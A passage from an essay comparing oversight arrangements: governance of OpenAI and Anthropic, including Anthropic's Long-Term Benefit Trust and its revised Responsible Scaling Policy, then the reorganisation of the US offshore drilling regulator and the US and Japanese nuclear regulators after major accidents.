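Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, argued that it had betrayed its charitable purpose by becoming a profit-making business. A ruling in his favour could have undermined the whole structure that the attorneys general had accepted. On 18 May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury was advisory, but that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims.

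The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise to remain a nonprofit (Fortune, 2026), so the restructuring survived without a court approving it. Musk asked for a separate final judgment so he could appeal early. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary written after August, reports that the court had not granted one and that the parties' remaining competition claims were continuing alongside mediation.

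For now, the attorneys general are the outsiders best placed to enforce the nonprofit's role. California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in suggests its attorney general is willing to take OpenAI to court.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it has no nonprofit parent. It has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold special Class T shares that let them elect and remove some of its directors. When Anthropic described the trust publicly in September 2023, it planned to let the trustees choose more of the board in stages, until they chose a majority.

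The trustees chose Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, as a director in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, in 2025. In April 2026 they added Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now made up a majority of its board.

Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting the company. Neil Buddy Shah, who has led the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, joined in June 2025, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, joined in January 2026.

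Anthropic's trustees have less direct power than OpenAI's committee. They receive notice of some major corporate actions, but their main power is to choose directors, who can dismiss the chief executive or delay a model. If the trustees objected to an imminent release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them. The directors would then face the same problem as OpenAI's board did in 2023, because Anthropic also depends on its employees and on investors who supply money and computing power.

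Stockholders can also change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees, and the required majority rises as the trust gains power. Anthropic called this rule a safeguard for an experimental arrangement. Such a rule is useful because the trustees choose their own successors, and without it there might be no practical way to correct trustees who had become incompetent or hostile to the trust's purpose.

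Stockholders have a financial interest in removing a body that could delay profitable products. The risk that they will do so depends on the size of the majority required and on which shares count towards it. Anthropic's 2023 announcement did not give the percentages. *Time* reported in 2024 that Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's largest investors, held no voting shares, which makes it less likely that either could control such a vote.

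Anthropic's planned share listing would change who owns the company, but would not by itself end the trust. A supermajority might become harder to assemble with thousands of new stockholders, because many small investors never vote. But large funds might be more willing than the founders to remove a constraint on profits. Any class of shares with extra votes would also affect the outcome of a vote. The listing documents should make the rules easier to inspect, since investors need to know who can appoint the board.

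A listing would also make it easier to sue over the company's public purpose. Under Delaware law, stockholders generally need 2 percent of the shares to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against that purpose, but in a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. OpenAI's planned listing would have the same effect. The critics have asked OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's Class N rights and the committee's contract would remain in force after the listing.

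### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In February 2026 Anthropic changed its main safety commitment while its oversight bodies stayed in place. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, set levels of danger and required stronger safeguards at each one. If a model's abilities grew faster than the company could build the safeguards, Anthropic would pause training until it had caught up.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, removed that pledge. The company now expects to delay development only if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds published plans for improving safety and regular reports on the risks of its models, and outside experts review some of these reports.

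Anthropic mainly argued that stopping alone might make the world less safe. If a careful developer paused and its competitors didn't, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its influence over rules and research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also argued that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company couldn't achieve some of the strongest security measures without help from governments.

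Critics replied that a pledge to pause matters only when pausing hurts the company. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it would have competitors, and it made the promise anyway. The new conditions also let the company judge its own position. It has no duty to stop if it is behind, and it can keep going while ahead by deciding that the risk isn't yet significant.

Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, was more sympathetic but still worried. He told *Time* that without fixed thresholds, danger might increase gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

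Anthropic's reasoning is strongest against a rule that would make it stop regardless of what anyone else did, and weaker as a reason for dropping the pledge without a firm replacement. The company could, for example, have promised to pause whenever its main competitors agreed to do the same, or let an independent panel decide whether its lead was large enough. Still, openly withdrawing a promise it no longer intended to keep was better than leaving it on the website and ignoring it. The risk reports may also give outsiders more evidence than the old policy did.

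The board approved the change unanimously, according to *Time*. The earlier version of the policy required the board to consult the trust before making changes, but not to get its consent. At the time of the vote, the trust's appointees were not yet a majority of the directors. The trustees don't seem to have published a view, so it is unclear whether they supported the change or objected privately. They could have tried to replace directors afterwards, but that would have been a drastic response to a disagreement over one policy.

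### Which changes need an outsider's consent

An outsider here means someone who does not work for the company, own part of it or sit on one of its governing bodies. Anthropic's trustees count as insiders by this definition, although they are independent of management. The table shows who must agree to each change.

| Change | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening the company's safety policy | No outsider | No outsider; the board decides after consulting the trustees |
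| Changing the powers of the oversight body | The nonprofit's board, after notifying California's attorney general | A large supermajority of stockholders can act without the trustees |
| Ending the state agreement that protects the oversight body | California's attorney general must consent | No comparable agreement |

OpenAI therefore has one external safeguard that Anthropic lacks, but it protects the committee's existence more than the rules the committee oversees. The memorandum would not require California's consent if OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework, as Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy. The committee could object, and it could still refuse a release that the new rules allowed. Anthropic's trustees would have to act through the company's board.

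Both companies could close part of this gap by contract. OpenAI could agree that changes to the committee's powers require the attorney general's consent as well as notice. Anthropic could give its trustees, or an independent body with no role in choosing directors, a veto over changes that weaken its safety commitments. However, a bad rule would take longer to correct, and whoever holds the veto might be wrong. Limiting the veto to changes that weaken a safeguard would reduce these drawbacks, because the company could still strengthen its rules without permission.

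## The US offshore drilling regulator after Deepwater Horizon

Government AI testing bodies are too new for anyone to know how their reorganisations will turn out in the long run, but some older regulators have records covering decades. The US offshore drilling regulator is a useful example because the government combined three jobs in one agency in 1982, separated them after the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, and put two of them back together in July 2026.

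Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded on 20 April 2010. The explosion killed 11 people, and the well leaked nearly 5 million barrels of oil over 87 days, the largest marine oil spill in US history.

### Three jobs in one agency

The Minerals Management Service was part of the Interior Department, which manages federal land and waters. It leased areas of seabed to oil companies, enforced safety and environmental rules on their rigs, and collected the government's share of the income. It had about 1,700 staff in 2010, according to *Department of the Interior (DOI) Reorganization of Ocean Energy Programs*, a Congressional Research Service report (Hagerty, 2012).

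These jobs could conflict. Suppose an inspector finds a faulty valve and wants to shut down a platform for two weeks. The shutdown would reduce royalties, the share of the oil's value that the company pays the government, and a reputation for strict inspections might discourage bidders at the next lease sale. The director who has to support the inspector is also responsible for the royalties and the leases. The agency collected more than $8 billion a year, so it was under considerable pressure to keep oil flowing. Concern about such conflicts had already led the United States to separate promoting nuclear power from regulating it in the 1970s.

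### What the Inspector General found

Two years before the spill, the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General documented close ties between the regulator's staff and the oil industry. Its *MMS Oil Marketing Group* (2008) examined the royalty-in-kind programme, in which the government took its share as oil or gas and sold it. Between 2002 and 2006, 19 employees, about a third of the programme's staff, socialised with companies they did business with and accepted gifts from them. Two of the 19 accepted gifts on at least 135 occasions combined.

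Most of the gifts were small. Investigators documented less than $7,000 worth for the nine employees they examined most closely, but federal rules allowed only $20 per occasion and $50 a year from any one company. Nearly all of these employees had attended annual ethics briefings. Some thought the rules didn't suit people who traded oil for a living, and one described the programme's goal as being "part of industry". The investigators also reported drug use and sexual relationships with company representatives.

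The Interior Department Office of Inspector General (2008) found that a consultancy had paid Gregory Smith, a senior manager of the royalty-in-kind programme, more than $30,000 to market the consultancy to oil and gas companies. The office's *Royalty-In-Kind Oil Sales Process* (2008) found that staff had changed oil sale contracts without clear criteria.

The next investigation concerned safety inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana. The Interior Department's Office of Inspector General finished its report, *Island Operating Company, et. al* (2010), three weeks before the explosion, and the department published it five weeks after. Inspectors had accepted meals, places in shooting contests and a trip to a college football game. Two employees admitted using illegal drugs. In the summer of 2008, one inspector carried out four inspections of a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there,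 which he later accepted.

Gifts alone don't prove that an inspector ignored a violation, but the report quotes a 2006 email in which an inspector wrote that he took gifts from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway". The inspector later denied ever receiving a gift in exchange for neglecting his duties, and federal prosecutors declined to bring charges after seeing the findings.

Many of the inspectors had worked on the same platforms and grown up in the same towns as the people they inspected. "Obviously, we're all oil industry," the district manager told investigators. Separating safety from leasing would not change whom the inspectors knew or where the agency could find experienced recruits.

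Enforcing the existing ethics rules seems to have helped. Gift-taking fell sharply after January 2007, when the agency dismissed a supervisor in New Orleans for accepting a gift. The agency was not reorganised until more than three years later.

### How the department split the agency

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency's break-up 29 days after the explosion. Its director resigned in May, and Michael Bromwich took over in June. The table lists each step and its legal instrument.

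| Date | Step | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2010 | Salazar orders the division of the Minerals Management Service into three bodies | Secretary's Order 3299 |
| 18 June 2010 | The Service becomes an interim bureau, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE) | Secretary's Order 3302 |
| 1 October 2010 | The Office of Natural Resources Revenue takes over revenue collection | Order 3299 and a rule transferring the royalty regulations |
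| 1 October 2011 | The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management takes over leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement takes over safety | Order 3299, as amended, and a rule dividing the remaining regulations |

Salazar could act alone because an earlier secretary had created the Minerals Management Service by order in 1982, without a statute. Salazar relied on a 1950 reorganisation plan that lets the secretary reassign functions within the department. He asked Congress to write the new structure into law. Committees considered bills to do so, but none passed.

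The revenue office became more independent than the safety bureau. Under the Interior Department's amended Order 3299, *Establishment of the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, the Bureau of Safety* (2011), the revenue office reported to the assistant secretary in charge of budgets. The leasing and safety bureaus had separate directors, but both reported to a second assistant secretary. The safety bureau could inspect rigs, summon witnesses, impose penalties and suspend a company's activities.

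### Staff, rules and leases

Salazar kept the staff. In the Interior Department's *Secretary's Priority Message* (2010), he told the 1,700 employees to continue in their existing roles unless a supervisor said otherwise, and assured those who had worked hard and behaved properly that they had nothing to fear. The message did not announce a general review or require employees to reapply, so the safety bureau would begin largely with the inspectors the old agency had hired. This kept inspections going, but it meant relying on ethics training and conflict-of-interest rules to deal with the social ties in Lake Charles.

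The existing regulations also carried over, and a final rule (BOEMRE, 2011) divided them between the two new bureaus. Safety regulations stayed in the same chapter of the federal code under a new heading, while leasing regulations moved to a new chapter. Companies that had to test their equipment before the change on 1 October still had to do so afterwards, but the safety bureau now enforced the requirement.

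Order 3299 contained no clause preserving existing leases. It probably didn't need one, because the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act makes the Interior Department responsible for offshore leasing, whichever bureau does the work. Hagerty reports that the department issued 181 new leases and approved 789 transfers of ownership in 2011, and that the leasing bureau noticed no difference in the process.

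### How the new bureaus performed

In February 2011, before the reorganisation was complete, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, put Interior's oversight of oil and gas on its list of high-risk programmes. According to GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2012), it did so partly because it doubted that the department could reorganise and keep up its normal oversight at the same time.

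The new bureaus also inherited poor records. GAO found that the inspection database had no correction date for about half of the violations issued between 2000 and September 2011, so officials often couldn't tell whether a company had fixed a dangerous fault. By September 2014 a new system held records of 104,126 violations, and about 99 percent had a date when the company corrected the problem or the bureau withdrew the violation.

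The number of inspectors grew more modestly. In October 2014 the department reported a net gain of 37 since the disaster, and its district offices were generally meeting their goal of inspecting drilling rigs every month. But hiring, training and keeping staff remained difficult. The safety bureau completed a workforce plan in 2013, but the leasing bureau did not complete one until 2016. In 2018 the leasing bureau also cancelled the contract for an electronic system for reviewing drilling plans, although by then companies were submitting more accurate plans.

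The safety bureau was slow to change some of its most important work. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) found that the bureau still used investigation policies and procedures from before Deepwater Horizon. The bureau had also started another internal restructuring, which GAO thought had done little to fix old enforcement problems and might weaken checks on environmental compliance. In February 2017, GAO added the restructuring of offshore oversight to its high-risk list.

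The safety bureau also struggled to concentrate inspections on the most dangerous production platforms. It began work on a plan in 2012 but halted a trial in 2016 because the method of estimating risk wasn't useful enough and the inspection instructions were unclear. GAO reported that headquarters had not properly consulted regional staff with long experience of similar inspections, who could have spotted the problems earlier. Keeping experienced staff was of limited use when managers didn't consult them properly. The department did not finalise its procedures for reviewing high-risk wells until August 2020, ten years after the spill.

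Petroleum News reported that, despite these problems, reviewers from an outside academy supported keeping the safety bureau independent. They noted that the two bureaus still depended on each other and recommended sending disputes between them to senior managers.

### The effects of the split, new rules and money

It is hard to measure how much the split itself improved safety, because the government also introduced new rules and provided more money. GAO did not assess the split's effectiveness in 2012 because the reorganisation had only just finished.

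The interim bureau issued the clearest new safety requirements before the split, while leasing and safety were still under one director. The Interior Department (2011) describes a drilling rule that set stricter standards for well design, cementing and blowout preventers, the devices that seal a well in an emergency. Another rule required companies to run comprehensive safety management programmes. A combined agency could therefore tighten its rules, at least under a determined secretary and soon after a disaster.

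Other improvements came from money and better management. Congress funded the new agencies, and a single agency could have used the same money to hire 37 inspectors or build a database of violations.

The split did give each body its own director, budget and mission. A safety director could ask for more inspectors without having to defend the leasing programme. After the split, companies reported their output to the revenue office, and the safety bureau checked those figures against its own field data. One agency had previously done both jobs. The separation made the figures more reliable but did not directly make drilling safer.

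The absence of another spill as large as Deepwater Horizon would prove little, because such disasters are rare. The combined agency operated for 28 years before one occurred. A record of cases in which the safety bureau stopped work against the leasing bureau's wishes would be better evidence, but GAO's reviews do not seem to include such a record.

### The merger of 2026

The Interior Department has reversed part of the split. Secretary Doug Burgum announced the plan on 3 April 2026, and on 10 July he signed an order that merged the leasing and safety bureaus into the Marine Minerals Administration. The revenue office remains separate.

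The Interior Department's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, relies partly on the same 1950 plan that Salazar used. Because the split had no statutory basis, Burgum could undo it as easily as Salazar had made it. The order transfers all the staff, authorities and obligations of both bureaus and keeps their regulations in force, so it has the savings provision that Salazar's order lacked.

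Burgum justifies the merger mainly on grounds of efficiency. The order cites duplicate managers, computer systems and support staff in two bureaus that already shared offices. AP's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies separated after 2010 Gulf oil* (2026) reports that the department also expects faster drilling permits. An association of offshore companies supported the merger, arguing that two overlapping agencies cause delays and inconsistent decisions.

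The order also plays down the conflict between leasing and safety. It says that reviews of Deepwater Horizon mainly blamed failures by companies, not the structure of the old agency, and that the safety reforms remain in the regulations. The merger doesn't repeal any drilling rules, but a safety regulator is supposed to catch companies' failures. In 2011 the same department listed the old agency's conflicting missions among the weaknesses the spill had revealed.

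Combining safety with leasing is also inconsistent with keeping revenue collection separate to avoid conflicts of interest, because leasing raises money too. One sale in June 2012 drew about $1.7 billion in bids. A recent law requires 30 more lease sales in the Gulf over the coming decades (Schuler 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*). The new agency's director will have to hold those sales and enforce safety on the resulting wells.

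Two days before Burgum signed the order, senior Democrats in Congress asked GAO to investigate whether the merger would weaken oversight, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026). The Democrats called the separation a "firewall" between developing resources and overseeing safety. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that people who investigated offshore regulation at the time of the spill have also warned against the merger.

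The new director has until April 2027 to decide who has authority over safety enforcement inside the agency, and must report by July on improvements to inspections. That decision will matter in a case like the faulty valve. When the two bureaus were separate, a safety director who disagreed with the leasing bureau could take the dispute to the assistant secretary, but now a single director can settle it before anyone outside the agency hears about it.

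## Nuclear regulators rebuilt in the United States and Japan

Nuclear regulators have a firmer legal basis than the drilling agency that two interior secretaries reorganised by order. The US Congress passed a law in 1974 separating the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion, and Japan's parliament did the same in 2012, after the Fukushima disaster. Both new regulators inherited most of their staff. Existing American reactors kept their licences on the old terms, while existing Japanese reactors had to qualify again under new standards.

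### Why Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) built nuclear weapons, ran national laboratories and, from 1954, encouraged companies to build nuclear power plants and licensed the plants. During the 1960s, a growing number of critics argued that its rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant locations were too weak, according to a history by its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

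The AEC's commissioners were supposed to help the nuclear industry grow, so they had a conflict of interest whenever a safety question threatened to delay construction. In hearings in 1972 and 1973, experts from the agency's own laboratories doubted that emergency systems would cool an overheating reactor core as well as the agency assumed. Accepting those doubts would have slowed the industry.

By 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should promote and regulate it. Supporters wanted this because a licence from an agency that also promotes nuclear power does little to reassure people who live near a reactor.

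### How the 1974 law moved the work

The U.S. Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and divided its work between the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a new Energy Research and Development Administration. The Act addressed almost every problem that could arise in the handover.

| Item | What the law did with it |
|---|---|
| Licensing and regulation | Moved to the NRC |
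| The AEC's other work, including weapons and research | Moved to the research administration |
| Staff, contracts, property, records and unspent money | Followed the function they served |
| Permanent employees | Could not lose their job, grade or pay because of the transfer for one year |
| Licences, permits, rules and contracts | Stayed in force until someone with authority changed or revoked them |
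| Pending applications and lawsuits | Continued as before, with the new body replacing the AEC where necessary |

The last two rows are the savings provision, which let a power company halfway through a licensing hearing in January 1975 continue with the same application. The NRC opened on 19 January, about three months after the president signed the law.

Congress put five commissioners in charge of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), with staggered five-year terms and no more than three from one party. The president could remove a commissioner for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a standard removal protection. The NRC also had to report abnormal occurrences at nuclear plants to Congress every quarter and make the details public, a duty the US testing centre for AI does not have.

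The national laboratories went to the research administration, an arrangement that could have left the NRC dependent on the agency promoting nuclear power for technical knowledge. Congress therefore gave the NRC its own research office and required the research administration to provide research services and access to its facilities, for which the NRC would pay. The NRC also gained authority over some of the research administration's demonstration reactors.

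### What Three Mile Island revealed

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission to investigate, chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not given priority to overall safety. One of the NRC's own commissioners said he still thought the agency was "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

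The law had removed the duty to promote nuclear power, but many of the people and habits had moved across unchanged. The inquiry didn't rely only on that commissioner's opinion. It found several practices that favoured getting plants open:

- When a safety problem affected many plants, NRC staff labelled it "generic" and could then license each plant without solving it. In 1976 an expert committee advised studying more kinds of accident before the Three Mile Island reactor began commercial operation. Staff called this a generic issue, and the reactor got its licence two years later with the issue unresolved.
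- The NRC considered requiring more instruments for diagnosing accidents as early as 1975, but opposition from an industry association delayed the requirement. Missing temperature readings later added to the confusion in the control room.
- The main inspector for the reactor completed an inspection shortly before the accident by reading company records and interviewing staff. He did not examine any equipment.

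Inherited licences caused a related problem. In 1975 the NRC adopted a stricter plan for reviewing reactor designs but decided not to apply it to plants that already had construction permits, including Three Mile Island. The plan would have required more than one way to trigger the system that sealed the reactor building. Without this, the building stayed unsealed for several hours after the accident began. The inquiry thought the delay made little difference to the small amount of radiation released, so the example shows a gap in the rules rather than serious harm.

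The inquiry judged the NRC unable to ensure an acceptable level of safety with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes. Its *Commission Recommendations* proposed replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator whose term would not match the president's. Carter instead kept the commission and gave its chair more authority. The NRC also stationed inspectors at every plant and required existing plants to make many changes. By 1989 the NRC was reporting substantial improvements, though this was its own assessment. Much of the daily work therefore changed only when an accident prompted a second reform after the separation of 1974.

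### The NRC since May 2025

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). In it, he accused the NRC of the opposite fault from the one Kemeny found, arguing that the agency tried to protect Americans from remote risks without considering the drawbacks of having less nuclear power. He pointed out that only two of the reactors the NRC had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. Slow licensing is only part of the explanation, because utilities also cancelled many reactors when costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they expected.

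The order required the NRC to cut staff, although its licensing teams could grow, and to reduce its safety advisory committee to the legal minimum. The agency had to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and finish rewriting its regulations by late November 2026.

Trump could claim some support from Congress for this change of direction, because Congress had already instructed the NRC in a 2024 law to regulate efficiently and avoid unnecessarily limiting nuclear power. But Congress had not told the agency to abandon its safety standards, and the order went further than the law by requiring staff cuts and asking the NRC to reconsider its basic model of radiation risk.

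Three weeks after signing the order, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had chaired the agency under President Biden. Hanson's term ran until 2029. He said Trump had removed him without cause and contrary to existing law. The White House defended the president's right to remove executive branch officials and did not publicly accuse Hanson of any of the faults listed in the 1974 law.

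Removal protection does not stop a dismissal from taking effect immediately. The official has to sue, and a court has to find the protection constitutional and be willing to enforce it. The Supreme Court had made such enforcement less likely in May 2025, when it let Trump keep members of two labour boards out of office while they challenged similar dismissals. This weaker protection also affects the commissioners who remain. Bradley Crowell, another Democrat, told senators in September 2025 that he could be fired on any given day.

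By late 2026 the NRC had finished some of the changes Trump ordered:

| Date | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | Broad overhaul of the rules on licensing and overseeing reactors | Proposed |
| October 2026 | Applicants may reuse safety evidence from reactors that the Energy or Defense Department has authorised | Final |
| 3 November 2026 | Fixed schedules for hearings in which opponents contest a licence | Final, for cases announced from 3 December |
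| 17 November 2026 | Narrower reviews by the safety advisory committee | Due to take effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant objections arrive |

The overhaul could matter most because it covers so much of the agency's work. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes it as part of an effort to refocus the NRC on encouraging new nuclear power. That would restore part of the mission Congress took from the regulator in 1974, although the research and weapons work would stay elsewhere.

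The NRC presents the October rule as another way for applicants to show that a design is safe. Opponents feared that it could bypass independent civilian oversight because some military data may be classified, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The NRC replied that it would still do its own reviews, and it added a passage confirming that safety standards had not changed. Whether the NRC keeps that promise will depend partly on who does the reviews. The agency was losing staff faster than usual, and the White House proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time jobs in 2027. Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the people leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks".

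The NRC dropped some proposals after hearing objections. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that it abandoned plans to limit representation by people who aren't lawyers in licensing hearings and to require opponents to argue the merits of an objection before finding out whether the agency would hear it.

NRC staff set aside this same advisory committee's advice at Three Mile Island in 1976. Under the new rule, the committee would no longer routinely review applications to renew licences, and it would lose the right to propose a new regulation and receive an answer within 90 days. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) notes that the committee had nine members and that its chairman supported the rule. The commissioners could still ask the committee for particular studies, but they would then choose which questions their outside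 critics examine.

### What Japan's parliament found in 2012

Japan's main nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between the two during their careers. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three reactors melted down.

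Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician and former head of the Science Council of Japan. The commission had the legal power to demand documents and interviewed more than 1,100 people. In July 2012 it concluded that the disaster was "manmade" and resulted from collusion between the government, regulators and TEPCO. It called their relationship a typical example of regulatory capture.

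The investigators had evidence of what the company and its regulators had done before the accident:

- NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut all power to the plant. NISA knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this but did not order it to act.
- In the early 1990s a second official body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, told power companies they need not plan for a long loss of all power. It then asked the companies to write the justification. NISA ignored several requests for the evidence, and the investigators had to use their legal powers to get it.
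- Power companies lobbied through their trade federation against binding rules on severe accidents, which regulators had left to voluntary action.
- TEPCO postponed checks on whether its older reactors could withstand earthquakes, and NISA let it do so.
- After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US NRC had required American plants to prepare for the loss of large parts of a site. NISA learned of the measures but did not pass them on to the companies.

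The request for a justification is especially strong evidence of capture because the regulator asked the industry to supply reasons for a decision that suited the industry. The failure to pass on the American measures is weaker evidence, since secrecy or carelessness might also explain it. A separate government inquiry under the engineer Yotaro Hatamura reported the same month and emphasized poor preparation more than collusion. But it did not have the same mandate from parliament, and the two explanations are compatible because a captured regulator has little reason to insist on preparation.

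### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

The Diet passed the law creating a new regulator two weeks before Kurokawa's commission published its findings. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) opened in September 2012 and replaced both NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission. It is administratively attached to the environment ministry, but its chair and four other commissioners decide independently of the minister. The prime minister appoints them for five years with the Diet's consent and can dismiss them only on grounds listed in the law.

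The authority was a new institution, but its secretariat opened with roughly 460 employees, more than two-thirds of them from NISA. Japan had few other people who knew how to inspect a reactor. In 2014 the authority also absorbed a technical organisation that had supported NISA. This brought its staff to about 1,000 and gave it more specialists of its own.

To loosen the staff's ties to METI, the law included a no-return rule, which bars employees of the secretariat from transferring to a government organisation that promotes nuclear power. Before 2012, an inspector who embarrassed METI might have had to work two years later for the people he had embarrassed. Under the rule, an inspector's promotions should depend on the regulator.

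The rule had two exceptions. During the first five years, an employee could return if the authority found a compelling reason, after considering the person's wishes and abilities. The rule also covered only organisations that promote nuclear power, so an ambitious official could still return to other parts of METI and hope for a career there.

The rule also doesn't prevent METI officials from moving to the regulator and rising there. In July 2022, former METI officials held all three of the secretariat's top posts. That December, it emerged that secretariat staff had discussed longer operating lives for reactors with METI officials several times before the authority's commissioners formally took up the subject. The talks began without the openness the authority had promised, though they did not prove that METI dictated the outcome. The authority later decided to keep and publish records of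 such meetings.

The new operating rules tested the commissioners' independence two months later. The government wanted to let reactors run beyond 60 years by not counting time they had spent shut down, and to move control of the limit to METI. The NRA kept responsibility for checking the safety of ageing reactors. It approved its part of the change by four votes to one, an unusual split for the authority. The geologist Akira Ishiwatari voted against it because he did not think the change was based on new scientific knowledge or would improve safety.

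### Old reactors under new standards

Japan's new standards took effect in July 2013. They require stronger protection against earthquakes, tsunamis, long power failures and core meltdowns. Unlike the American review plan of 1975, they apply to existing reactors. Before restarting a plant, a company that already held a licence had to apply for approval of its changes and show that the plant met the new requirements.

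By the end of 2025 the authority had approved 18 reactors and refused one. Companies had restarted 14 of the 54 that Japan had before the disaster. The single refusal understates how strict the authority was, since owners chose to scrap 11 older reactors outside the Fukushima area, often because upgrades would have cost too much. Owners of other reactors were still waiting for a decision or had not applied.

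The refusal concerned Tsuruga 2, on Japan's west coast. The authority rejected the reactor in November 2024 because its owner could not rule out an active fault beneath it. The review took nine years, partly because the owner had altered geological data in its application without explanation.

The authority has also acted against reactors and companies it had approved. When Kyushu Electric missed the deadline for building an anti-terrorism facility at its Sendai plant, the authority refused to extend it, and the company shut down a working reactor in March 2020. In 2021 the authority barred TEPCO from moving fuel at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failures. The ban, which kept the plant closed, lasted until December 2023. NISA, by contrast, had allowed TEPCO to postpone safety checks for years.

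An International Atomic Energy Agency team that visited Japan in 2016 credited the Nuclear Regulation Authority with independence and transparency but found weaknesses in its inspections and technical skills. Japan then changed its law to give inspectors freer access to plants, and in 2020 it introduced a new inspection system that drew on the American one. In 2025, Trump ordered the NRC to revise that American system to reduce "unnecessary burdens".

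Peer reviews have limits as evidence. An IAEA team visited Japan in 2007 and described its legal framework as comprehensive, though it recommended clarifying the relationship between NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission. The team did not uncover the dealings later found by the Diet's investigators, who had legal powers to obtain documents.

### Too lax or too slow

Kunihiko Shimazaki, a seismologist, was one of the authority's first commissioners. In 2016, after leaving, he argued that the formula used for the Ohi plant underestimated how strongly the ground could shake. The authority kept its estimate. In December 2020 a court in Osaka cancelled the authority's approval of two Ohi reactors because officials had not properly considered whether to allow for stronger earthquakes, and the government appealed. Other critics object that the authority doesn't assess whether people near a plant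 could evacuate, so a reactor can pass the review even if the only road out would flood.

Power companies and politicians in the ruling party complain that reviews take far too long. The authority's standard review period is two years, but its review of the Tomari 3 reactor in Hokkaido took 12, from July 2013 to July 2025. While reactors stood idle, Japan had to burn more imported gas and coal, which raised costs and pollution.

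The length of a review is a poor measure of the regulator's efficiency, because companies caused some of the delay by submitting weak geological evidence. Reactors may also stay closed after approval while owners seek local consent. Shimazaki's criticism is more serious because it concerns whether an approved plant is safe. Both complaints can be true, since a regulator may spend years checking a fault and still use a formula that underestimates the risk.

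### Staff, licences and incentives compared

Both countries kept the old regulator's staff because they needed people who understood reactors. The American law protected their jobs during the transfer but did little to change their attitudes, and Kemeny's inquiry found the same attitudes four years later. Japan's no-return rule addressed one reason inspectors had to please the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The rule probably helped, but the events of 2022 suggest that former colleagues can keep cooperating even if none of them go back to the ministry.

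The treatment of old licences made a bigger difference. The US savings provision prevented a legal gap, but it did not require anyone to check whether old approvals were good enough. Japan made companies prove that their reactors met the new standards, which gave the new regulator a reason to examine its predecessor's work. The cost was high, and Japan had to replace a large share of its electricity supply. A country could avoid some of that cost by keeping old licences in force for a fixed period and reviewing the most dangerous plants first.

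Companies' incentives also changed more in Japan. An American plant could keep running while the NRC considered a new requirement, so its owner gained from delay. A Japanese reactor stayed shut until the authority approved it, so delay cost the owner money and gave it a reason to supply better evidence. The same arrangement also encouraged the industry and its political allies to press for faster approvals, and the no-return rule does not protect against that pressure.

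## The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau under hostile leadership

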